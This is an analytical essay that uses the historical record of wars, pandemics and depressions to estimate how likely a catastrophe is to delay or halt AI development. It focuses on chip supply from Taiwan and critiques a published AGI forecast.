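The First World War split the world's leading scientists into two camps that had little access to each other's new work. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) documents the split partly through the date stamps that Harvard's librarians put on arriving journals. A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war and about 500 days in 1917. Scientists held 443 large international congresses from 1900 to 1914 and only seven from 1915 to 1918. The division outlasted the war because Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues, and they formally ended the boycott only in 1926.

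Iaria and colleagues collected papers published in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930 and identified each author's country. After war broke out in 1914, the share of citations that went to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85 percent. Citations to prewar foreign work did not fall in the same way. Scientists were apparently still willing to cite their enemies but had not seen their latest papers.

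Iaria and colleagues then compared scientists who had relied on the best work from the enemy camp, such as American biochemists, with those who had relied on the best work from their own country, such as American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30 percent relative to the biologists'. Scientists who lost access to foreign research also did less work worthy of a Nobel nomination and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in American patents. Deaths in the war don't explain the gap. A check of more than 6,500 obituaries found that scientists who depended on foreign research were no more likely to die than others.

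This is strong evidence that the fields that lost contact slowed down, but it doesn't show how much science as a whole slowed. The comparison cancels out anything that affected every scientist equally, so the 30 percent excludes any general fall in output. Some of the best science also continued. Einstein completed general relativity in Berlin in 1915, and Heisenberg published the first version of quantum mechanics in Germany in 1925, while the boycott was still in force.

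During the First World War, engineering moved toward weapons. Fritz Haber's German chemical weapons unit included seven future Nobel laureates, and aircraft improved quickly because of military demand. The war also helped some American inventors later. Iaria and colleagues cite research which found that American patenting rose in the 1930s because the US government had forced the licensing of German patents. On balance, the war slowed basic science and redirected engineering. Progress did halt locally in Russia, where industry did not return to its 1913 output until about 1926, after a revolution and a civil war.

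### The 1930s: fewer patents, faster productivity

American patent applications did not recover from the Depression before the United States entered the Second World War, and in 1941 they were still 42 percent below their 1929 level. Field (2003) nevertheless argues in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* that technology advanced faster in the United States from 1929 to 1941 than in any other comparable period. He bases this on total factor productivity in the private economy outside farming.

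| Period | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1919–1929 | 2.02% |
| 1929–1941 | 2.31% |
| 1941–1948 | 1.29% |

The result depends on the end year. John Kendrick, who compiled the data, stopped at 1937 and found slower growth in the 1930s than in the 1920s. But 14 percent of American workers were still unemployed in 1937, so he was comparing a weak economy with the boom year of 1929. Field chose 1941, when unemployment was down to about 10 percent. The military build-up had begun, but only 2.5 percent of American military spending for 1941 to 1945 came in 1941.

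*The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) rejects Field's ranking of the 1930s as first for productivity growth. It allows for the rising education of workers within each occupation, which Kendrick had not done, and covers about 80 percent of the private economy in detail, compared with his 50 percent. It estimates that productivity grew by 1.86 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, compared with 1.98 percent from 1948 to 1960 and 2.21 percent from 1960 to 1973. The 1929–41 rate was still above the average of 1.3 percent for 1899 to 1941. Field repeated his claim in 2026, and the ranking remains in dispute. The dispute makes little difference here, since both estimates are inconsistent with a decade of stagnation.

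Productivity is an imperfect guide to invention in these years. *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (Field, 2026) gives three causes for the surge. Two of them, the last stage of factories' switch to electric power and a wave of public building that included highways, airports and dams, mostly put existing knowledge to wider use. *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years* (Field, 2006) found that manufacturing productivity grew only half as fast during the Depression as in the 1920s, while gains in transport, public utilities and distribution offset the slowdown.

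His third cause, industrial research, is better evidence about the frontier. Employment in research and development rose from 6,274 in 1927 to 10,918 in 1933, and to 27,777 in 1940. Some of the first increase may have come before the crash of 1929, but the second came entirely in years of high unemployment. Companies founded an average of 73 research laboratories a year from 1929 to 1936, compared with 66 a year from 1919 to 1928. DuPont's chemists invented nylon in this period.

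Most of the fall in patent applications during the Depression came from people who invented on their own. Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti (2022), in *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation*, count 227,000 patents by independent inventors in the 1920s and 133,000 in the 1930s, a drop of 41 percent. Patents by firms rose from 156,000 to 172,000. Independent inventors often relied on money from wealthy people nearby, and much of that money disappeared in the Depression, whereas large firms could pay for research out of their own earnings.

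Babina and colleagues tested the role of finance by comparing counties where at least one bank suspended business between 1930 and 1933 with counties where none did. Patenting by independent inventors fell 13 percent more in the counties with suspensions, and the gap lasted for 70 years. Large firms in those counties patented relatively more, and they seem to have hired some of the inventors who could no longer work alone.

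The loss to technology was smaller than the loss of patents. The drop in patents by independent inventors was mostly in lower-quality ones, and an earlier version of *Crisis Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti) found no observable change in the number of later citations. *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?* (Nanda and Nicholas, 2014) found that bank failures harmed firms with research laboratories, particularly in capital-intensive industries. The national effect was limited because enough of these firms were in counties with healthier banks or in industries that needed less capital.

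The Depression therefore shifted invention from individuals to company laboratories but did not stop it. It may also have sped up technological progress, but productivity estimates conflict on this point. Nearly all this evidence is American, but the United States was the leading industrial country and one of the hardest hit, so a halt at the technological frontier should have been visible there.

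### What the Second World War sped up and what it held back

Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* finds one major break in the long trend, around the Second World War. Britain built the Colossus machines to break German codes, and the US Army paid for ENIAC, an electronic computer for calculating artillery tables. Engineers in Germany and the United States had started on automatic computers before their governments took much interest, so the technology would probably have arrived without the war, though nobody can say how much later.

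The war also changed which other technologies improved. The US government's Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) contracted out research on a scale the country had rarely seen. In *America, Jump-started*, Gross and Sampat (2020) traced all the inventions it funded. They found that the contracts set off clusters of high-technology work around the country, with more new companies and jobs, and that the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention as a whole shifted permanently toward the technologies OSRD had funded.

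NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* credits federal support with a surge in wartime patenting. But total patent applications fell 25 percent, from 60,863 in 1940 to 45,493 in 1943. Both can be true if research grew in the fields the government funded and shrank elsewhere. The government also kept some defense-related patents secret, which complicates the count.

Civilian industry did much worse. According to a 1946 government study that Field cites, output per hour outside the munitions industries fell in 1942 and 1943, stayed level in 1944 and grew again in 1945, with little net gain over the war years. The United States had the world's most productive factories, so this interruption of about three years is the closest any case on the list comes to a halt at the frontier. Some industries stopped completely, and American carmakers built almost no civilian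 cars from early 1942 until mid-1945.

Even in weapons production the gains were uneven. Labor productivity in making airframes rose by 160 percent in less than three years, but output per hour across the munitions industries grew by only about 25 percent from 1939 to 1944. Field describes the war as a detour for productivity, because manufacturers had to make unfamiliar products and most of what they learned became useless when the fighting ended. He also cites shortages, such as that of natural rubber. Japan's conquests in 1942 cut off 97 percent of American supplies, and the government had to finance a synthetic rubber industry.

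Field's findings are compatible with those of Gross and Sampat, because a war can hold back most industries for several years and still produce technologies that are useful later, such as radar, microwave technology and atomic energy. Which effect is larger depends on the technology and the time period considered. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat caution against generalizing too far from World War II to other settings.

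The Second World War and its aftermath halted some technologies in several countries. Germany and Japan lost much of their industry to bombing, and the Allies then banned aircraft production in Japan until 1952 and in West Germany until 1955. Britain was undefeated, but it shut down its public television service from September 1939 until June 1946, although wartime work on radar improved many of the components that television needed.

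The Korean War of 1950–53 barely affected the technological frontier compared with the world wars. It destroyed much of Korea's industry and clearly halted progress there, but the fighting stayed on the peninsula. In 1951, Bell Laboratories announced the junction transistor and the US Census Bureau took delivery of UNIVAC, one of the first commercial computers.

### The five pandemics

The 1918 influenza is the only one of the five that reached the threshold for a severe pandemic, and its effect on invention is hard to separate from that of the First World War. *Lockdowns and Innovation* (Berkes, Deschênes and colleagues, 2020) uses monthly patent filings for 50 large American cities from 1910 to 1926. Patenting peaked in early 1917, when the United States entered the war, and declined until around October or November 1918, when it rebounded sharply as influenza deaths peaked. The war ended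 that November, so it probably explains both the decline and the recovery, and any effect of the disease was too small or too short to stop the rebound.

Berkes and colleagues designed the study to answer a different question, whether restrictions on public life harmed invention. They compared cities where school closures, bans on gatherings and quarantines totaled more than 90 days with cities where they were shorter. The two groups had followed similar trends before the pandemic and did not differ significantly during it. Afterward, patenting in the cities with longer restrictions was 7 to 12 percent higher relative to the others. One possible reason is that a coordinated response reduced uncertainty and kept businesses intact.

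This is reassuring about restrictions but much less informative about the disease. If influenza had lowered patenting by 10 percent in every city, a comparison between cities would not detect it. The monthly national pattern is better evidence of the disease's effect, as are the patent commissioner's reports for 1918 and 1919, in which Berkes and colleagues found no sign that the pandemic affected the number of applications.

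The scores for the 1889, 1957 and 1968 pandemics rest only on the dates of inventions, but these pandemics killed a far smaller share of the world's people, so a large effect was unlikely. Herman Hollerith's electric tabulating machines processed the 1890 American census, and German engineers sent electric power 175 kilometers from Lauffen to Frankfurt in 1891. Jack Kilby built the first integrated circuit in 1958. Astronauts first landed on the Moon in 1969, and Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971.

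COVID-19 is the only case that happened while modern AI was being developed. American patent applications fell by 2 percent in 2020 and another 0.4 percent in 2021, according to preliminary figures in IPWatchdog's *It's Not Just COVID* (2022). Coyle and Hampton found in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) that the cost of computation had continued to fall rapidly. It had been falling more slowly since the mid-2010s, so the pandemic can't have started the slowdown.

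AI development continued through the COVID-19 pandemic. OpenAI published GPT-3, then the largest language model of its kind, in May 2020, but it had probably done most of the training before the lockdowns. PaLM is better evidence because Google announced it in April 2022, two years into the pandemic. Google used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train it, roughly eight times the 3.1 × 10²³ that OpenAI had used for GPT-3. DeepMind presented its protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 in late 2020, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. These dates show that AI development didn't halt, but chip shortages and closed offices may have delayed it by some months without the dates revealing it.

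### The completed tally

The Napoleonic Wars are the oldest case and have the thinnest evidence. Britain, the leading industrial country, was at war for most of 1803 to 1815 but was never invaded. Richard Trevithick ran a steam locomotive on rails in Wales in 1804, Robert Fulton started a commercial steamboat service in New York in 1807, and *The Times* of London began printing by steam in 1814. Fighting and blockades cut much of continental Europe off from British machines and engineers, and parts of the continent probably fell further behind.

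| Event | World frontier | Local halt |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars | No halt | Probable in parts of continental Europe |
| 1889 pandemic | No visible effect | None known |
| First World War | Slowed in basic science, redirected to weapons | Russia |
| 1918 pandemic | No lasting effect | None known |
| 1930s depression | Redirected to company laboratories, possibly sped up | None known |
| Second World War | Redirected, sped up in computing, slowed in civilian industry | Germany, Japan and others |
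| Korean War | No halt | Korea |
| 1957 pandemic | No visible effect | None known |
| 1968 pandemic | No visible effect | None known |
| 2020 pandemic | No halt, at most a short delay | None known |

Some poorer countries may have stagnated for five years in the 1930s, so "none known" is only weak evidence that none did. Ruling it out would take a study of each country's industry. The pattern for wars is much clearer. Three of the four wars caused local halts and the fourth probably did too, so we should expect a large war to stop technological progress in some of the countries where armies fight or bombs fall.

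### From ten events to a frequency

None of the ten events halted the frontier, but the next one still could. Laplace's rule, applied to events instead of years, gives a chance of 1/(10 + 2), or 8 percent, that it will. The Jeffreys prior for yes-or-no trials gives 0.5/(10 + 1), or about 5 percent. Ten cases are too few to rule out a much higher figure. If each event had a 26 percent chance of causing a halt, there would still be a 5 percent chance that none of the ten did.

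Slowdowns are more common than halts. Two of the ten events, the world wars, slowed important fields for several years. For k cases in n events, Laplace's rule gives (k + 1)/(n + 2), so the chance that the next such event causes a slowdown is 3/12, or 25 percent. This figure is less reliable than the one for halts, because "slowed" has no fixed threshold and both wars sped up other fields.

The calculation treats a world war and the 1968 influenza as equal tests of whether technology can survive a disaster, although the war was plainly the harder test. Adding mild events always lowers the estimated chance of a halt. With a hundred minor epidemics on the list, Laplace's rule would put that chance below 1 percent, even though we would have learned nothing about severe events. An estimate for severe events should therefore exclude the four pandemics that fell short of the severe threshold, which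 leaves six cases.

Leaving out the four shorter European wars has the opposite effect. All four count as great-power wars, and none halted industrial progress. Henry Bessemer, for example, patented his process for making cheap steel in 1855 and 1856, during and just after the Crimean War. The table shows how the estimate changes depending on which wars are included.

| Events counted, none with a halt | Number | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior |
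|---|---|---|---|
| The full list | 10 | 8% | 5% |
| The full list, four shorter European wars and the 2009 pandemic | 15 | 6% | 3% |
| Four major wars, the 1918 pandemic and the 1930s depression | 6 | 12.5% | 7% |
| The same six, with everything from 1914 to 1945 as one event | 3 | 20% | 12.5% |

The last row allows for links between the events. Troop movements helped to spread the 1918 influenza, war debts made the Depression worse, and the Depression helped to bring Hitler to power. Counting these four disasters as one long crisis leaves three independent cases in the record. That is a somewhat extreme assumption, because each disaster could have stopped progress on its own and didn't. The number of independent cases is probably between three and six.

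Dividing the list by type of event would raise the estimates further, but only because Laplace's rule gives its prior more weight when there are fewer events. The rule gives 17 percent for the four wars, 14 percent for the five pandemics and 33 percent for the one depression. The 33 percent comes mostly from the prior, and the evidence from the 1930s suggests that depressions are not the most dangerous of the three.

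### Could the record be hiding a halt?

A looser definition of a halt would change the score for one of the ten events, the Second World War. Advances in radar, aircraft and atomic physics kept the frontier as a whole moving during the war, but American civilian industry made almost no progress for about three years. If we counted three years without improvement in civilian production as a halt, there would be one halt in ten events, and Laplace's rule would give 2/12, or 17 percent. The original definition makes war look less disruptive because improvement in any field is enough to prevent a halt. For a forecast about a single technology, it is more useful to ask whether governments in a crisis would fund that technology, as they did computers, or shut it down, as Britain did television.

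Survivorship could also bias the list. Nobody would be left to record a disaster that killed everyone, so a historical list can't include one, however likely it was. This matters little for a five-year halt, because most people would survive to write about it. A more ordinary form of the bias is that we know which inventions appeared in wartime but not which ones failed to appear, such as those that young scientists killed in the trenches or the Holocaust might have made. This bias can hide a long delay much more easily than a halt.

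The starting date leaves out the two collapses people mention most often. The end of Roman rule in western Europe set building, trade and manufacturing back for centuries, and the Pantheon's dome in Rome remained the world's largest for about 1,300 years. The halt was huge but local, because Constantinople continued to build on a grand scale and Chinese inventors went on to develop printing and gunpowder. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people around 1350. Work on a major enlargement of Siena's cathedral stopped and never resumed, but European mechanical clocks and firearms kept improving over the following decades, and Gutenberg was printing with movable type by about 1450.

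Adding these two cases and counting neither as a halt would lower Laplace's figure from 8 to 7 percent. Counting one as a halt would raise it to 2/14, or 14 percent. But people remember these cases because they were so terrible, and a fixed list should prevent that kind of selection. A fair extension would also include the Mongol conquests, the Thirty Years' War and many other disasters, and for most of them nobody can date improvements closely enough to detect a five-year gap. The two cases are more useful for showing that a collapse can last for centuries once a region loses its cities, trade and skilled workers.

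For the next severe event, 8 percent is still a sensible middle estimate of the chance of a halt at the frontier. The six severe cases give 7 percent under the Jeffreys rule and 12.5 percent under Laplace's. The estimate is closer to the lower figure because Laplace's rule tends to overestimate the chance of things that have never happened. Most reasonable ways of compiling the list of cases give between 4 and 20 percent.

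That range doesn't extend to a nuclear catastrophe. The Second World War killed far more than 10 million people, but over six years, and it left American cities and laboratories almost untouched. In all four wars on the list, the leading industrial country escaped invasion and heavy destruction at home. Britain was no longer the leader by the time it was bombed. No past event shows what would happen if the leading country lost its main cities in a day.

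## How likely such an event is to halt AI development

The historical record suggests that a severe war, pandemic or depression has about an 8 percent chance of halting technological development as a whole for five years or more. AI may be easier to interrupt than most technologies, because it depends on a few chip factories, very large investments and a lot of electricity. But chips already in data centers would keep working through many crises, and governments at war might pay for more AI. How far the chance for AI differs from 8 percent depends on the event.

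### Where AI chips come from

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the specialized chips used to train and run AI systems, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design their own chips but rely on TSMC to make them, and most of its factories are in Taiwan. TSMC's share of the world's advanced chips was over 90 percent in late 2026, according to CNBC figures cited in UA.News' *TSMC розпочала п’яту фазу чипового кампусу в Аризоні за $265 млрд*. The company makes nearly all of its newest chips, the 2-nanometer generation, in Taiwan.

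Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking capacity is smaller than TSMC's share of AI chips, and it is falling. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, estimated that Taiwan had 71 percent of the world's advanced capacity in 2021 and expected it to have 58 percent by 2030, when the United States would have 22 percent. Another TrendForce estimate, reported by SemiMedia, puts the American share in 2030 at about 28 percent.

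OECD's *The chip landscape* counts capacity in wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips. In September 2025, Taiwan could process 1.55 million wafers a month for advanced logic chips, compared with 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China. Planned factories would add 0.62 million in the United States and 0.47 million in Taiwan. These figures understate how hard Taiwan would be to replace, because they include every logic chip below 20 nanometers, and the best AI chips need 5-nanometer technology or better.

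TSMC's main site outside Taiwan is in Arizona. Its first factory there is in mass production, and the company plans to start it at the second in the third quarter of 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC Arizona expansion on Friday*. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that equipment should start arriving at the third in September 2027. TSMC expected Arizona's output to grow 1.8-fold in 2026, with a share of working chips comparable to Taiwan's, according to The Standard's *TSMC says global chip market to hit US15 trillion by 2030*.

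Arizona's plants could not simply take over from Taiwan's, because an AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* identifies processor wafers, memory and packaging as the three main bottlenecks in production. TSMC planned to begin work on Arizona's first advanced packaging plant only in 2026, so if Taiwan's production stopped soon, Arizona could have finished wafers but few places to package them. South Korea has by far the most memory capacity, so a war there could also interrupt AI development.

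Samsung and Intel are the obvious substitutes for TSMC. Both had 2-nanometer products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), and Zeng (2026) reports that the share of working chips from Samsung's 2-nanometer process is gradually rising. The problem is quantity, since advanced factories were already short of capacity in 2026, and TSMC's chief executive told customers at a ceremony in Arizona that he had no more wafers to share.

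### What would keep AI development going

A war over Taiwan would cut off new chips but leave most existing ones running. The world's AI computing power was equivalent to about 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, having grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to an annual AI report summarized by Taipei Times (2026). The United States has 5,427 data centers, more than ten times as many as any other country. AI companies could keep training models in them and move chips from serving customers to research.

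A depression would leave the factories standing, but companies might lack the money to use them. Large companies in the 1930s paid for research out of their earnings, and AI companies may not be able to do the same. TSMC's planned investment in Arizona alone comes to $265 billion. Governments could replace some of the lost investment, as they did when they paid for early computers during the Second World War.

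Government money would help less with a chip shortage. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 and began making advanced chips there in 2024, in peacetime and with engineers available from Taiwan. A wartime government could take over existing chips and electricity much faster than it could build a factory. It might use them to improve AI, or for code-breaking, weapons design and other work that does little to advance the AI frontier.

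### One attempt to put numbers on it

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 0.4 percent chance of *transformative AGI* by 2043, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiplied ten factors, three of which were the chances of avoiding derailment by war, pandemics and depression. The next table separates the chance of each event from the chance that the event, if it happened, would delay transformative AGI past 2043. They gave no separate estimate of the chance that a pandemic would cause such a delay, so the two pandemic entries for that chance are the last column divided by the first.

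| Event | Chance that it occurs | Chance that it then derails AI | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe war | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| Natural pandemic | About 18% | 28% | 5% |
| Engineered pandemic | About 3% | Over 100% | 5% |
| Depression | 10% | 50% | 5% |

The chance of avoiding all four is 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 60 percent. Most of the remaining 40 percent is the risk of war, mainly a war over Taiwan.

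**War.** The 40 percent is a judgment based on several forecasts. In 2021, six superforecasters gave a 14 percent chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths within five years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders extended this to 36 percent over 15 years, though their period was closer to 20 years, which would give 45 percent. They also used polls in which 6, 11 and 7 percent of international relations experts expected such a conflict within a year. They treated the average share, 8 percent, as a yearly probability and got 71 percent over 15 years, but the share of experts who expect a war is not the probability of one.

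Their own starting figures were about 30 percent for a war over Taiwan and 10 percent for a global war. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.70 × 0.90, or 37 percent. They then raised the estimate by only 3 points, to 40 percent, because a country about to lose an AI race might attack. Lawfare makes a related argument, that Beijing could try to slow American AI if it thought a breakthrough was near, although it could do that by withholding supplies instead of fighting. Other forecasters have been more worried. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a Manifold market at about 37 percent for an invasion before 2030 alone.

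The 75 percent figure depends on how long the world would be without TSMC's chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that even a bloodless invasion would stop production. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had said that the company's factories need constant contact with suppliers and engineers abroad, and that an invasion would make them inoperable. Workers might refuse to run them, and either side might sabotage them. Manufacturers elsewhere would have no spare capacity, and adapting a chip design to another company's process takes a long time.

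These are good reasons to expect a delay of several years after an invasion. But some of the forecasts behind the 40 percent figure count any conflict with 100 deaths, and a naval clash of that size might leave the factories running. Multiplying the 40 percent by the effect of an invasion therefore overstates the risk.

The 18 percent chance of a natural pandemic over 20 years assumes a 1 percent yearly chance of one like that of 1918. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attribute this rate to Marani and colleagues' warning that the risk could triple. Tripling the rate in the original article, once in 400 years, gives 0.75 percent a year, or 14 percent over 20 years. The journal had corrected the article a few months earlier, and tripling the corrected rate gives 0.34 percent a year, or 7 percent over 20 years. If such a pandemic still had a 28 percent chance of derailing AI development, the chance of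 derailment by a natural pandemic would be 2 percent instead of 5.

The essay also lists a 66.8 percent chance of another pandemic like COVID-19 within 20 years, at a yearly risk of about 2 percent. The correct figure at that rate is 33 percent, because 66.8 percent (0.98^20) is the chance of avoiding one. This error doesn't seem to have affected the final estimate.

The estimate for engineered pandemics is harder to defend. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected forecasts that implied a 2 to 6 percent chance of a severe one by 2042. The upper end comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 3 percent chance of human extinction from an engineered pandemic within a century, scaled to 20 years and multiplied by ten because less deadly pandemics are more likely. They halved the range to allow for AI arriving first, doubled it to allow for better biotechnology, and settled on 5 percent between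 the two results. But their summary gives a 3 percent chance that such a pandemic occurs, so the chance that one derails AI can't be higher than 3 percent.

**Depression.** The 10 percent figure comes from counting the Great Depression as the only depression in about 200 years that slowed American technology. The 50 percent figure has no source. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite a fall of more than 40 percent in American patent applications, but much of it came from independent inventors, while company laboratories grew. Their other example, the mild recession of 1969, is more relevant to AI. They suggest it may have set back travel to other planets by decades, because Congress declined to pay for successors to the Apollo program. A technology with few funders can lose its funding in a recession that barely affects other technologies.

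### Objections and replies

Readers challenged these estimates online, and one objected to the timing. The essay's arguments about an AI race and engineered viruses depend on very capable AI already existing or being close, yet the essay applies the higher risks to the whole period up to 2043. If AI became that capable only in 2041, there would be little time for it to provoke a war that delayed its development. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they expected early, expensive AGI to precede transformative AGI by quite some time, so the higher risks could apply for years before transformative AGI arrived. That answers part of the objection, but the higher risks still shouldn't apply to the early years. The mistake matters little for war, whose risk they raised only slightly, and more for engineered pandemics, whose risk they doubled.

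The same reader pointed out that the essay assumes a huge expansion of chip production before 2043. If dozens of new factories opened around the world, losing Taiwan would matter less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that they had perhaps relied too much on the present distribution of factories. Capacity forecasts to 2030 only partly support the objection, because they still place more than half of the world's advanced capacity in Taiwan.

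They also denied assuming that AI would be impossible without TSMC. They said losing it would delay AI by a few years, which might have a 50 percent chance of pushing AI past 2043 if it would otherwise have arrived in the last five or ten years of the period. The essay's figure is 75 percent, but that also covers nuclear war. Using 50 percent instead would lower war's contribution from 30 to 20 percent.

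A war might even speed up AI development. One reader estimated a 20 percent chance, roughly, that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely. The chance would be higher for a war before about 2030, because governments would have time to build factories and fund research, and close to zero for a war in 2041. This is a guess, but the effect of timing is plausible because an emergency program would need several years to make up for the chips destroyed in the war.

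The reader who had objected to the timing also argued more broadly that the forecast should include good luck, such as an international race or an economic boom. Giving three such surprises a 5 percent chance each of putting AI back on schedule raised the essay's forecast from 0.4 to about 14 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted that including them was reasonable. The change is so large because their forecast started near zero, leaving many failures that good luck could reverse. If a forecast starts at 50 percent, a 10 percent chance of derailment lowers it to 45 percent, and adding a 3 percent chance that good luck puts AI back on schedule raises it to 46.5 percent (0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.03).

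The essay advises readers who expect transformative AGI within 5 or 10 years to reduce its derailment figures substantially, since a war can't delay AGI that has already arrived. If the 40 percent chance of war is spread evenly over 20 years, it becomes 12 percent over 5 years and 23 percent over 10. The essay gives such a war a 75 percent chance of derailing AI, so the overall chance of derailment by war would fall from 30 percent to 9 percent over 5 years or 17 percent over 10.

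### What a three-year loss of chips would do

Suppose that a war cuts off all new AI chips from the start of 2029 to the end of 2031. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a way to convert such a loss into a delay. They measure ability by *time horizon*, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. Their model has two equations, where Y is the time horizon, A the quality of algorithms, C the computing power used for training and E the computing power used for experiments:

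**Y = F(A × C)**

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

The first equation makes the time horizon depend on both algorithms and training. The second makes the pace of algorithmic progress depend on how many experiments researchers can run, and the parameter β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Since time horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that the two growth rates are proportional. If computing power grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

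Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their model on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of AI models that come in several sizes but use nearly the same algorithms within each family. Time horizons rose with computing power at a similar rate in both, though the rise leveled off somewhat for the largest models. They don't consider this result decisive. They also applied their model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which computing power grows more slowly after about 2028. In that scenario, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80 percent of the time is delayed by seven years.

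By this rule, AI makes no progress while computing power stays flat. If computing power is flat from the start of 2029 to the start of 2032, a capability that was due at the start of 2035 still needs six years of progress at the old pace when growth resumes. At that pace, it arrives at the start of 2038. If the new pace is a fifth faster, it takes 6/1.2 = 5 years and arrives at the start of 2037. If the new pace is a fifth slower, it takes 6/0.8 = 7.5 years and arrives in mid-2039.

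| Due at the start of | Old pace from 2032 | A fifth faster | A fifth slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Start of 2033 | Late 2032 | Spring 2033 |
| 2035 | Start of 2038 | Start of 2037 | Mid-2039 |
| 2045 | Start of 2048 | Spring 2045 | Start of 2052 |

Growth could plausibly be faster if a blockade only idles Taiwan's factories while other countries build their own, but it is more likely to be slower if the war destroys the factories or frightens investors. The longest-range forecast is the most sensitive to this, because a small change in pace has more time to add up.

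The war delays all three capabilities, but whether it makes a forecast fail depends on the deadline. A forecast that the first will arrive by the end of 2030 fails at every pace. A forecast of "by the end of 2039" still comes true for the first two, and the third would have missed that deadline even without the war. At the old pace, the war would make a forecast for the end of 2039 fail only if the capability was due between 2037 and 2039.

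Keeping some chip factories open would not prevent a long delay, because AI's recent pace depends on making far more chips every year. When computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, about 70 percent of it is less than a year old. If production stayed at its 2028 level for three years, computing power would triple instead of growing 36-fold, and the delay would be about two years. If production fell to a fifth of that level for the same period, the delay would be 2.7 years.

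The calculation may overstate the delay for capabilities that are nearly finished, because researchers would keep improving algorithms on the chips they had, although more and more slowly. If doubling the number of experiments doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, and algorithms supply half of all progress, then under the second equation the capability due in 2030 would arrive in the middle of 2032 instead of at the start of 2033. The dates for the other two capabilities would barely change, because finding the easier ideas early leaves harder ones for later. The delay could be much shorter if AI systems learned to improve their own software with little extra computing power, a possibility the model excludes.

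### Nuclear catastrophe

Estimates of the chance that a nuclear catastrophe would interrupt AI development rest on argument alone, because no large nuclear war has happened. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 10 percent chance of nuclear war between great powers before 2043 and a 70 percent chance that such a war would delay AI past their deadline. Their 10 percent is a compromise between forecasts of very different events: 2 percent for a nuclear war that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, and 20 to 45 percent for world wars and great-power wars of any kind. The central estimate of 2 percent for a nuclear catastrophe over 13 years rises to only 3 percent over 20 years.

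The 70 percent is also a judgment, but there are strong reasons for a high figure. Many leading AI researchers work around San Francisco and London, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think losing thousands of them could set AI back years. An attack on American cities would also damage power grids, ports and data centers. Survivors wouldn't have to start again, because they would have copies of published research and many AI models. But they would probably repair food and electricity supplies before training new systems.

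A nuclear catastrophe could happen far from the AI industry. A war between India and Pakistan might kill 10 million people without damaging a laboratory in California or a chip factory in Taiwan, although a nuclear winter could still ruin harvests worldwide. Of the five routes to nuclear catastrophe that experts considered in 2024, three would directly threaten AI laboratories or chip supplies: a war between Russia and NATO, one between China and the United States, and one in Korea. If these three account for 60 percent of nuclear catastrophes and delay AI by at least three years 90 percent of the time, and the others do so 30 percent of the time, the chance that a nuclear catastrophe causes such a delay is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.30, or 66 percent.

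### A range for each event

The next table gives a central estimate and a range for two outcomes, a three-year delay and a five-year halt, assuming the event happens before the AI capability would otherwise arrive. A three-year delay is enough to make any forecast with less than three years of slack fail, and a five-year halt does the same to nearly any forecast with less than five. The two outcomes overlap, so their chances should not be added.

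| Event | Delay of at least three years | Halt of at least five years |
|---|---|---|
| Great-power war without a nuclear catastrophe | 30% (10–50%) | 8% (3–20%) |
| Nuclear use with fewer than 10 million deaths | 5% (2–15%) | 1% (0.5–5%) |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 65% (40–90%) | 40% (20–75%) |
| Severe pandemic | 15% (5–30%) | 4% (1–10%) |
| Pandemic on COVID-19's scale | 2% (0.5–5%) | Under 1% |
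| Global depression | 25% (10–50%) | 5% (2–15%) |

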